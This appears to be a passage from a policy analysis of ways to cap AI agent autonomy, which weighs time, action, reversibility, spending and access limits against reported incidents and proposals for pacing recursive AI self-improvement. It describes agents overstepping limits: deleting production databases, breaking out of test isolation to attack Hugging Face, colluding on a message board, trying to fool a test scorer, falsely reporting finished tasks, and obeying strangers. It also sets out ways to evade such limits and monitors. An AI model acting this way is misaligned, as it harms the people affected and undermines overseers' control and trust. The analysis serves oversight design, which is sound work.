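A narrower key would have stopped the agent without blocking any ordinary work. The AI Incident Database reports that the key was meant only for managing web domains but gave blanket permissions, because Railway offered nothing narrower. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower keys existed but that Railway had not made it obvious which one to choose. In either case, PocketOS could easily have believed it was complying with an access limit when it wasn't.

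Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo this kind of deletion, but a request sent directly by software took effect immediately. A rule that sent every deletion without an undo period to a person for review would have caught the agent's request. Railway has since added the 48-hour period to direct requests. It also recovered the data, which PocketOS could not have done by itself, but the disruption lasted 30 hours. The deletion would count as irreversible under a rule that allowed a day for recovery, but not under one that allowed a week.

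The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* relays a Financial Times report that Amazon's Kiro agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in December 2025, interrupting a service for 13 hours. Amazon instead blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions. Its explanation supports access limits, because a correctly configured role would have prevented the interruption whether a person or an agent was using it.

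### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Amodei gives this as one of his reasons for slowing AI development. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They used a shared software store to exchange messages and to reach the internet. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that outside investigators counted 1,200 agents that exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

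In this case, the agents got past an access limit that was already in force. OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand, but the agents exploited flaws that nobody knew about. An inspector who tried to open a web page from inside the test environment would probably have found nothing wrong.

A time limit, such as a daily stop for review, might have helped. The agents had rebuilt their message board by 8 July, after OpenAI unknowingly wiped an earlier one, and they broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. A daily stop would have come at least twice between those dates, and cybersecurity tests can usually wait for a day. But the reviewers would have had to recognise what they were seeing. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI did not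 connect its own agents to the break-in until 20 July.

A limit on computation would probably have ended many of the runs earlier. OpenAI found that agents with extremely large reasoning budgets drove most of the incident. Many of these agents were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. But a small budget would also have cut short honest attempts at the hardest tasks, and OpenAI ran the test to find out what its models could do.

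Requiring approval would have been enough only if the software checked who gave it. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then treated another agent's "GO" on the message board as authorisation and went ahead.

OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. It estimates that the monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but this may be optimistic because OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This time limit starts only after an alert, so it interrupts ordinary work only when an alarm is false.

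OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. These agents did not need to break any isolation, because a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. They had been told there was no internet access. An inspector who tried to open a web page would have found the fault immediately, and closing the connection would not have blocked any legitimate work.

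A spending limit would not have prevented the harm in one of these runs, because Claude already had in effect no money to spend. It needed a phone number to open an email account, and tried and failed to obtain money for one. It then found a free email provider and used the account to publish malicious software, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In another run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets. A cap of 100 outside addresses, counted by the network, would have stopped that run early without affecting ordinary runs, which should have contacted no outside addresses.

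### Three actions that Anthropic's check blocked

Anthropic also describes three actions that Claude Code's automated check blocked inside the company. In one, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to stop processes on about two thousand pods (small groups of programs that run together on a computing cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. The third was Claude's choice of the administrator role for read-only billing access.

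A reversibility limit would have treated these actions differently. Nobody can reliably withdraw a report after strangers have copied it. The shutdown would have destroyed any work that the training jobs had not saved. If 300 processors at $3 an hour had each lost ten hours of work, the loss would have been $9,000 of computing. But an administrator could cancel the billing role in a minute, so the limit would have allowed the grant, even though whoever held the role could then do irreversible things. A reversibility limit should therefore judge a grant of access by the worst action it makes possible.

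Anthropic chose these examples to promote the check, and they don't show how often it blocks legitimate work. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check is useful. But false alarms alone could produce a similar figure. At the 0.4% error rate from Anthropic's earlier test, about 10% of sessions with 25 actions would include at least one false alarm, if errors are independent (1 − 0.996<sup>25</sup>).

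### Orders from people who are not the owner

None of the five units depends on who gives the agent its orders. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents fail. The agents had email accounts and could run any command on their own virtual machines. Some obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information or used resources without limit. Several reported that they had finished a task when they had not.

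The invoice agent would face the same problem if a stranger emailed it to ask for a supplier's price list. An access limit would reduce what the stranger could obtain, and a step budget would end an endless loop, but these limits also need a rule about whose instructions the agent follows. The false reports are a reason for a reviewer to check the records rather than the agent's summary. Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, so their study shows that these failures happen but not how often.

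### Comparing the limits

The table shows the value at which each limit would have stopped the agent. The word in brackets is a rough judgement of how much ordinary work that limit would also have stopped.

| Failure | Time | Kinds of action | Reversibility | Money | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | Seconds (most) | Changing live data during a freeze (none) | Only if recovery had to be very fast (some) | Never | No writing to live data (little) |
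| PocketOS deletion | Under nine seconds (most) | Deleting a storage volume (little) | No recovery within a day (little) | Never | A key for web domains only (none) |
| Hugging Face break-in | A day, with a competent review (little) | Entering outside systems (none) | Copying outsiders' data (none) | Only as a computing budget (some) | No internet, but the agents broke through |
| Anthropic's test runs | Unknown | Entering outside systems (none) | Copying outsiders' data (none) | Never | No internet, if someone had tested it (none) |
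| Report on a public site | Seconds (most) | Posting outside the company (little) | Any disclosure (little) | Never | Approved websites only (some) |
| Mass shutdown | Unknown | Stopping more than 20 pods at once (some) | Losing unsaved work (little) | Only if lost computing counted (little) | The agent's own jobs only (some) |
| Administrator role | Seconds (most) | Granting administrator rights (little) | Only if the rule counted what the role allows (little) | Never | No power to grant such roles (little) |

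Limits on kinds of action look best in the table, partly because it is easy to name the right kind to forbid after a failure. Someone listing forbidden actions beforehand would have had to think of storage volumes, pods, billing roles and code-sharing sites. Access limits need less foresight because they exclude whatever the job does not require. Their main weakness, as the Hugging Face case shows, is that a capable agent may find a way through them.

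Publicised failures are also a biased sample. People notice a deleted database immediately, whereas a company might pay a supplier twice every month for a year before anyone notices. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations that Claude had entered, and neither had detected it. Some reports are poorly sourced. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* relies on a newspaper's unnamed sources, while the producers blame a "technical breakdown".

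All seven cases in the table involve programming or cybersecurity, and none involves a payment, so they are not evidence against spending limits for an agent that pays invoices. Limits that work also rarely make the news, so the table cannot show how often time or spending limits have prevented harm.

### How sharp thresholds change behaviour

A limit can also change the behaviour of the people it binds. Many French labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees, and French firms cluster just below that size. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on the whole population of firms to estimate that the cost of these laws is equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

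If each employee costs a firm €40,000 a year, the fiftieth would add about €46,000 in regulatory costs (2.3% of 50 × €40,000) on top of their own pay, so the owner might well stop at 49. An earlier version of the study found that workers lose most from the rules and small firms gain most. It estimated the overall loss at below 1% of GDP if wages can adjust freely, but above 5% if they can't fall.

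A French firm that stays at 49 employees gives up the work of the people it doesn't hire. The manufacturer would give up much less to stay below a payment threshold, because its agent could pay a $30,000 bill in two halves. A thief who knew that payments above $20,000 need approval could forge an invoice for $19,900. A regulator could look for clustering by comparing the number of payments just below and just above the threshold, although suppliers often charge round prices, which would confuse the result.

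A gradual rule gives people less reason to keep payments just below a threshold. For example, the chance that someone reviews a payment could equal its size divided by $20,000, with every larger payment reviewed. A $19,900 invoice would almost always get a review. If someone split $20,000 into four payments of $5,000, each would have a 25% chance of review, and the chance of at least one review would be 68% (1 − 0.75<sup>4</sup>). With daily payments of $120,000, this rule would require up to six reviews a day on average, compared with one or two under the fixed threshold.

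### Which limits are cheapest to evade

The table ranks the five units from easiest to hardest to evade. Here, the money limit is a cumulative total enforced by a bank. A limit on single payments would be near the top, because an agent can split a payment with almost no effort.

| Unit | A way to meet the wording only | What it costs the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Use a faster model, or a script that answers "Shall I continue?" | Almost nothing |
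| Kinds of action | Allow every Python command | One line in a settings file, and perhaps a script |
| Reversibility | Keep backups that nobody has practised restoring | Storage, and the risk of failing a drill |
| Access | Describe the job so broadly that it justifies every login | Some explaining, and logins that an inspector can test |
| Money | Open a second account at another bank | A signature, and a second set of bank records |

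This order depends on who enforces the limit. A limit on kinds of action would be much harder to evade if the bank or cloud provider refused the forbidden requests, because the deployer couldn't change that with a settings file. The cumulative money limit is the hardest to evade, yet an ordinary spending limit would have stopped none of the seven failures. The manufacturer therefore has good reason to combine several limits, so that one can stop failures that another misses.

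### A combined rule for the invoice agent

A rule for the manufacturer's invoice agent could have four parts:

1. **Access.** The agent has its own login. It can read the mailbox and the order system, edit supplier records, email suppliers already on file, and pay from one bank account. It can't open the shared folder with the old script.
2. **Spending.** The bank refuses any payment that would take the total for the past 24 hours above $150,000. It also refuses to pay more than $1,000 a day in total to accounts that the accounts manager has not confirmed.
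3. **Approval.** A clerk must approve every change of bank details after phoning the supplier on the number already on file. The accounts manager must approve every payment above $20,000.
4. **Steps.** All copies of the agent together may make 800 tool calls a day. They then stop until a clerk has read the log.

The rule treats most ordinary payments as reversible, and gives more protection to those that are large or go to a new account.

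On a normal day, the agent receives 48 invoices worth $120,000 and makes about 480 tool calls. One invoice is for $31,000, and the manager takes two minutes to check and approve it. Another comes from a supplier that has changed banks. The clerk spends ten minutes confirming the change by phone, and the manager spends two more confirming the account with the bank. The agent pays the other 46 invoices on its own. In total, people spend 14 minutes on work that would take clerks almost five hours, and neither the spending limits nor the step budget stops anything.

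A thief poses as a regular supplier and emails new bank details with an invoice for $18,000. The agent tries to update the record, and the software asks the clerk to approve the change. The clerk is busy and approves it without phoning the supplier. The invoice is below $20,000, so the manager never sees it. The agent orders the payment, but the bank refuses because the manager has not confirmed the account.

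Suppose the agent then splits the bill into 18 payments of $1,000. The first goes through and the bank refuses the other 17. The agent looks for another way to pay, but its login doesn't give it access to any other system that could help. It keeps retrying until it has made 800 calls, then stops. The clerk opens the log and finds hundreds of refused payments to the same new account. The manufacturer has lost $1,000, and some genuine invoices have to wait until the next day.

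The loss would be larger if the manager also confirmed the account without checking it. The thief could then send several invoices, each below $20,000, and take whatever remained of the $150,000 daily limit. That would be $30,000 on a day with $120,000 of genuine payments, and most of the limit on a quiet day. The step budget mainly stops endless retries and loops, and would not help here because paying a few forged invoices takes few calls.

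These limits would interrupt staff only 50 times a month if ten suppliers changed their bank details. The clerk would make ten phone calls, and the manager would confirm ten accounts and approve 30 large payments. This would take about three hours a month, whereas clerks would need 100 hours to process all 1,000 invoices. Requiring approval for every payment would cause 1,000 interruptions. If the agent asked a person about 22% of its tool calls, the rate in Waghmare and Sufi's broader test, it would cause about 2,200.

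Two or three requests a day are few enough for people to read carefully, and inserting an occasional fake request would show whether they do. But the agent would still handle at least 960 invoices a month on its own, so this rule would barely slow the handover of work to the agent. If the manufacturer also had clerks check a random tenth of the invoices, at two minutes each, review time would roughly double, to a little over six hours a month.

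## Limiting autonomy in AI research itself

The combined rule for the invoice agent would barely slow the handover of work to agents, and few people would mind that for invoices. The stakes are higher at a company that develops AI, where agents help build stronger models, which can then take over more of the research. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the loop had made AI advance "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

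Two months earlier, in July 2026, employees of leading AI companies had urged the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,386 signatures by September, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum. Any such tool would need a unit of measurement, and time, actions, reversibility, money and access mostly fail as units for AI research, though they work tolerably well for invoices.

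### One research run under the five limits

Suppose an AI company asks an agent to make its training program more efficient. The agent copies the program, changes one thing, and trains a small model on eight processors for two and a half hours. It keeps the change if the model learns as much with less computation. At $3 an hour for each processor, an experiment costs $60. The agent runs several experiments at a time and completes 300 in a week, for $18,000. It finds ten changes that each save 2% of the computation.

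If the savings multiply, the ten changes together save about 18% (1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>). After four such weeks, the company could train the same model with less than half the computation (0.98<sup>40</sup> is about 0.45), or train a stronger one with the computation it already has.

The numbers above are invented, but agents are already good at this kind of work. Tom's Hardware's *anthropic warns ai self improvement could end in lost human control* describes an Anthropic test of how much models can speed up training code. The best result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

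An hourly check-in would hardly slow the research agent, because its experiments keep running while it waits for an answer. A researcher who checks on it will find nothing alarming.

If the company forbade the agent to edit code or run experiments, the work would end. It could instead allow only a person to add the agent's changes to the main training program or start a large training run. That limit could be in force while the work continues, but the person deciding wants a more efficient program and will probably say yes.

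A reversibility limit would never apply, because anyone can delete the copied program and the small models. But the staff would still know after the deletion which ten changes worked.

Spending limits work no better, because an experiment costs less than many of the manufacturer's invoices and $18,000 a week is very little for a leading AI company. If the company owns the processors, there is no payment for a bank to see.

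An access limit would stop the run immediately, because the agent needs both the training program and the processors. But a permanent limit would end the work, so it is more a ban on automated research than a way to pace it.

A cap on automated AI research has to restrain the company that runs the agent, writes its permission rules and keeps its logs. That company wants every step the agent takes as well as the result, whereas in the recorded failures somebody would have wanted to stop at least one step.

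### What it means for Claude to lead 26% of the research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies measure how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the companies divide their computing power. On the first measure, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

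The rating scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026), a proposal from the research group Epoch AI for tracking the automation of AI research. O\*NET is the US Labor Department's database of the tasks that make up each occupation. Unlike a capability test, the scale measures how much of the actual work AI does. Anthropic's own models assign the ratings.

People still supervised the work that Claude "led". In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) distinguishes three stages: people do the research with help from AI, AI does most of it while people supervise, and no human is involved. Parekh thinks the industry has reached the middle stage. If "led" corresponds roughly to that stage, about a quarter of Anthropic's research had reached it by August.

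It is hard to tell whether an agent led research or helped with it. In the invented research run, the agent chose the changes, ran the experiments and judged the results, so a rater would probably say that it led. If a researcher had given the agent a list of 300 changes to try, a rater might say that it helped, even though the experiments were the same.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the hours worked by interactive agents outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1, which is about 86% of the combined total. For the same month, Anthropic put the share of research led by Claude at 26%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the hours cover the whole company and an agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's. But a law that capped "the share of work done by AI" without specifying how to measure it could permit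 or forbid the same activity, depending on the measure used.

A company could also change the share of tasks led by AI without changing its research. Suppose its records list 100 tasks of equal weight, and AI led 26 of them. If the company merges those 26 into 13 larger tasks, the share falls to 15% (13 of 87). If it splits each of them in two, the share rises to 41% (52 of 126), which it might prefer when advertising its product. A researcher could also lower the share by retyping a plan the agent had drafted, so that the log shows a human plan.

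The company also chooses the rating model, its instructions and its input records. Still, a rater that regularly attributed other people's work to Claude would have produced a figure well above 1% in February. If Anthropic used the same rater and similar records for both months, the rise is probably mostly real, even if 26% is imprecise.

METR has studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress. According to a summary by Globaia, a science communication group, METR found that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

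METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence could also plausibly be read in several ways, so outsiders should treat the figures as informed guesses.

METR found that the current speed-up in AI research comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. A cap on the share of research led by AI would therefore not affect most of the speed-up. It would have a larger effect if agents took over the work they now assist with.

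### Shares, computing power and reserved decisions

Even if the share of research led by AI were measured perfectly, it wouldn't show how fast the research was moving. A company that doubled both its AI-led and its human-led research would stay at 26% while its models improved faster. A company could also stay under a cap by adding human-led work of little value. With a cap of 30%, a company that wanted 60 AI-led tasks would need 140 human-led ones, but those wouldn't have to be useful.

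*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and argues that no single one is enough. One is spending on computing as a share of all spending on AI research. A rising share could mean that machines are replacing researchers, and an accountant could calculate it without judging who led each piece of work. But the share would also rise if a company trained a larger model with the same staff, so it seems more useful as a warning sign than as a cap.

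Limiting the computing power that agents may use for experiments is more promising, because it restricts a resource that research consumes. Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift computing towards running a company's own models internally, and note that companies would need systems to classify what their processors are doing. A limit should cover the computation used both to run the agents and to carry out the experiments they start, because a company could otherwise reduce one and expand the other.

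Such a limit would weaken as the research succeeded. If the savings in the invented run also applied to small experiments, the same budget would allow more than twice as many of them after four weeks. The regulator would have to keep lowering the budget, and to do that it would need to know about efficiency gains that the company prefers to keep secret. A company could also have employees start the agents' experiments and record them as human work, so a budget would be harder to evade if it covered every experiment that an agent designed, started or analysed.

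Reserving decisions for people is the older idea. In 2024, an international group of scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) observes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. It makes four recommendations for companies whose agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development:

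- people at the company should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its systems, even as those processes become automated;
- it should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs;
- it should quickly tell its home government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from automated research;
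- it should secure its critical software against theft by outsiders, employees and agents.

Most of these would not restrict the research run described above, because the company authorised it and nobody stole anything. The requirement for understanding could slow it considerably if someone enforced it. If an agent finds ten improvements a week and the staff can properly study only three, the company would have to wait before using the other seven in a safety-critical part of training.

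Chan and colleagues suggest that a company could record how AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as setting research priorities, starting training runs and deploying models. It could also list the actions that agents may take with different levels of human approval. Governments could collect some of this information confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. A reserved list for AI research might then include choosing the research programme, changing the main training program, starting any run above a set amount of computation, and giving agents new permissions.

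This would apply to the run when its results are used in a stronger model, but it would not limit how quickly agents produce results for people to approve.

### Amodei's speed limit

The closest proposal to a cap on pace is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which dates from the end of November. It sets out five principles for legislation, one of which is a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, and limits on capability where safety has not kept up. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

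Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes at length the central passage, in which Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end is mundane work that models have long done, such as writing code to filter data. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei believes AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should do it.

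To draw a line between these extremes, Amodei proposes a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". During that time, nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

The waiting period is a temporary access limit. The agent in the research run could keep running on the old model, but the company couldn't switch it to the new one until the period ended.

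Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. Parekh adds that Anthropic may still use it for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the period.

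Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve safeguards. The company says no incident prompted this. The extra time helped it move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The delay probably slows Anthropic more than the 14-day wait does, because it holds up the next model itself.

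A wait delays the successor by less than its own length, because research continues with the old model. If the successor takes longer than the wait to build, the delay is roughly:

delay = W × (1 − a / b)

Here W is the length of the wait, a is the speed of research with the old model, and b is the speed with the new one.

| Wait | Delay if research is 1.5 times as fast with the new model | Delay if it is 10 times as fast |
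|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4.7 days | 12.6 days |
| 60 days | 20 days | 54 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 81 days |

The wait has its greatest effect after a large jump in capability, the situation that worries Amodei. If models became able to build their successors within days, and older models contributed little, a 60-day wait would allow about six generations a year and a 14-day wait about 26. A model's speed doesn't change the length of the wait, so a wait also avoids the main weakness of a limit on unsupervised working time.

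Companies could get around the rule as worded in several ways. For example, Anthropic's 14-day period starts after training, but companies save versions of a model during training, and one saved a week before the end may be nearly as good as the finished model. The rule should therefore cover unfinished versions too.

The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" is another weak point. A company could train ten models in succession, each 5% better than the last on some test, and say that none was significantly better than its predecessor. The tenth would be 63% better than the model the company started from. An agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a waiting period.

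The exception for safety work is harder to police. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can improve safety and also make the model a better research assistant. Anthropic's pledge depends on what the research is "aimed at", and only the company knows that for certain. A better test might be whether the resulting code or data goes into training a stronger model, although that test would also delay some useful safety work.

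Häggström objects that the pledge is far too weak. If six more generations of Claude led to AI that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days would delay that AI by only 84 days, even if all progress ceased during each wait. If each new model made research 1.5 times as fast, the formula above gives a delay of just 28 days. Häggström wants companies to stop unilaterally, because someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so.

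The criticism of the 14-day wait as a brake seems right. Amodei calls it only "a first small step" towards a speed limit, though Anthropic may at least learn how to run a wait and what staff find difficult about it. The 60 to 90 days in the legislative proposal would slow research more, but still by only a few weeks per generation unless the new models were far better.

### Dividing the credit between people and machines

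Many objections to these proposals begin with the question of how much AI itself contributes to progress in AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes evidence that the company's models speed up research, but Tom's Hardware points out that the report doesn't separate the contribution of the self-improvement loop from those of computing power, data and human research. In one of the report's studies, models chose a better next step than a human researcher in 64% of 129 cases. Anthropic had picked those cases because the human's choice left room for improvement, so the result doesn't show that models generally have better judgement.

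Better records would not completely solve this problem, because the contributions overlap. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) defines AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%. The 25% threshold is arbitrary, as Cotra says, but this test is clearer than asking who led each task.

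If Anthropic improves its models at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, removing AI would lower the rate by 40%, from 2 to about 1.2 times the old rate. Removing the researchers today would presumably lower it by far more than 60%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and AI make each other more productive, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

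This is a serious objection to a cap on the share led by AI, but it is much weaker against a wait. To enforce a wait, an inspector needs to know which model worked on which project and when, but doesn't have to decide whether the model or a person deserved the credit.

### When a signature is only a formality

Reserved decisions also avoid the attribution problem, but they depend on the people who sign them. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. If that output doubled, reading it would take the whole week. Employees have responded by building tools that make the agents' work visible and by monitoring agents in groups. This saves time, but they read only part of the work or a summary.

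Chan and colleagues argue that oversight requires both understanding the research and exercising informed control over it. They warn that researchers who no longer do hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Someone who signs off on a training run in 2028 may understand it less well than someone who signed off on a similar one in 2024, and the signature would not show the difference.

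They also suggest ways to test whether oversight works. In a test environment, a company could instruct an AI to sabotage experiments or manipulate results, and count how often oversight catches it. The company could also go back over real work to see how many defects got through at each level of review. The sabotage test resembles planting fake requests among payments, but is harder to do well because the test environment has to look like the company's real research systems.

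A regulator could tie the amount of automated research a company may do to how much planted sabotage its reviewers catch. If they missed too much, the company would have to reduce its agents' output or add reviewers until the results improved. Human review would then limit the pace of research, which requiring a signature alone does not do. However, an AI instructed to sabotage work may behave differently from one that does so unprompted, so a good score would not rule out unprompted sabotage.

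### Rivals and incumbents

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, that Elon Musk would never slow down, and that Anthropic's earlier call for one was not genuine. Musk and the heads of several other AI companies have since backed Amodei's September proposal, according to Parekh. But supporting a proposal is much easier than keeping a new model out of research for 90 days, so this is only weak evidence against Giansiracusa's claim.

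Competition probably explains why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks the American developers are usually within a few months of each other and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A 90-day wait that delayed one company by 30 days could erase much of its lead over an American rival, but it would change their relative positions much less if it bound both. Amodei concedes in his September essay that some of the necessary coordination is legally difficult and needs government support, and that an agreement with China would be hard to verify.

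A wait might still favour the leading companies, which can afford lawyers, evaluators and a few idle weeks that a smaller competitor may not be able to. Amodei's framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which partly answers this objection. But a newcomer would face the rules just as it became a serious rival, and might decide to stay below the threshold, as some French firms stay below 50 employees.

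In a June 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposes that the company with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else should have access to it. This would reduce the imbalance of power between the leader and the rest. Howard says that Anthropic instead uses its best model for frontier research and tries to prevent others from doing so.

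The frontier could still advance under this rule, although Howard says that "by definition" it would not. The second-placed company could use the leader's model to build a better one and take first place, and the former leader could then use that new model to overtake it. Progress might even be quick, because whichever company was behind would always have access to a model better than its own. Howard's rule therefore addresses the concentration of power much better than it addresses speed, which is consistent with his view that nobody should try to slow recursive self-improvement.

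Amodei's proposed law would forbid anyone, including rivals who rent the model from its developer, to use a much stronger model to improve frontier models during the wait. Anthropic's 14-day pledge binds only Anthropic, so if the company released a new model to customers on the first day, a competitor could start using it for AI research two weeks before Anthropic's own researchers did, unless the terms of sale prevented this.

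## Who can check a limit, and from what records

A company that limits its own agents can read its own settings and logs, but a regulator has to get this information from somebody. Six parties each handle part of the invoice agent's work:

- the model provider, which runs the AI model and answers the agent's requests;
- the maker of the agent software, which turns the model's output into tool calls;
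- the manufacturer, as the deployer;
- the cloud platform that rents out the machines the agent runs on;
- the owner of a system the agent acts on, such as a supplier with an ordering website;
- the bank, and the payment network behind it.

### What each party can see and block

In the table, "both" means that a party can see the unit and can also block whatever exceeds the limit.

| Party | Time | Kinds of action | Reversibility | Money | Access |
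|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Neither | Both, one request at a time | Can only guess | Sees amounts ordered, not totals | Sees the tools, not the logins behind them |
| Agent software | Both | Both | Both, if it saves earlier versions | Both, for payments it sends | Both, for its own tools |
| Deployer | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Cloud platform | Both, for its machines | Both, on its services | Both, on its services | Both, for rented computing | Both, on its network |
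| Owner of the system | Sees logins only | Both, in that system | Both, in that system | Both, for its own sales | Both, in that system |
| Bank or payment network | Neither | Both, for payments | Both, by holding payments | Both, for payments it handles | Both, for its accounts |

The deployer has the fullest view, but it is also the party most caps would restrict. The bank, the supplier and the cloud platform see much less, but they can refuse a request without relying on information from the manufacturer. When Railway extended its 48-hour undo period to requests sent by software, it protected all its customers, whichever agents they used.

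Limits on unsupervised time are the hardest for outsiders to enforce. A cloud platform can switch a machine off after an hour, but it has no record of whether a person checked the work during that hour. Only the agent software and the deployer have that record, and the deployer can often change the software's settings.

Agent software may not offer the necessary controls. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while four ran autonomously without one. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a usage limit. Some products may have undocumented controls.

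Responsibility for an agent can also be split between companies. HubSpot, a business software company, lets customers build agents that run on OpenAI's models. The customer decides which actions need approval. Approval is on by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. A limit that bound only "the developer" would therefore not cover a customer who switched approval off. Staufer and colleagues also observe that neither the platform nor its customer can fully see what the other contributes.

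### Why a model provider cannot see a session

Nearly all the agents in the index use models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but those companies can't reliably enforce a limit on a whole run's time or spending, mainly because requests to a provider's public interface arrive separately. The invoice agent, for example, makes about 300 tool calls for 30 invoices. Anthropic could examine one call that orders a $900 payment, but it has no reliable way to tell which other calls belong to the same run, so it can't measure how long the agent has worked or how much it has spent in total.

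A request usually includes the conversation so far, so a provider could try to link requests by matching their histories. This would probably fail whenever the agent software shortened the history or started a new conversation for each invoice or subagent. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it also makes that software. A time limit imposed on model providers would therefore work for Claude Code but not for most other agents built on the same model.

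A provider also can't see what happens after its model responds. Anthropic can't tell whether the financial trades that Claude orders take place, or whether a person reviews them first. Claude estimated that a human was involved in 73% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected human involvement when there was none. But some agents that appeared to work alone may have had a reviewer whom Anthropic couldn't see.

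The law could require agent software to attach the same session number to every request in a run. The provider could then count the minutes and steps. But the deployer would control the numbers and could avoid a one-hour limit, for example, by starting a new one every 59 minutes. The provider would also learn much more about how each customer works. A cap on total tokens per account needs no session numbers.

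### Identifying agents

An agent identifier would let a bank or website recognise that a request comes from an agent and, ideally, see whose agent it is. A supplier could then add up the orders from all of a manufacturer's agents, and a cloud platform could ask a person to confirm any deletion that an agent requests.

Few agents identify themselves reliably. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents published stable browser labels and network addresses that a website could check. Six of the 30 used labels like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, so they looked like people. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent digitally signed its requests, which lets a website use a public key to confirm where they came from. To enforce a cap on one deployer, the website would also need to know who was using the agent.

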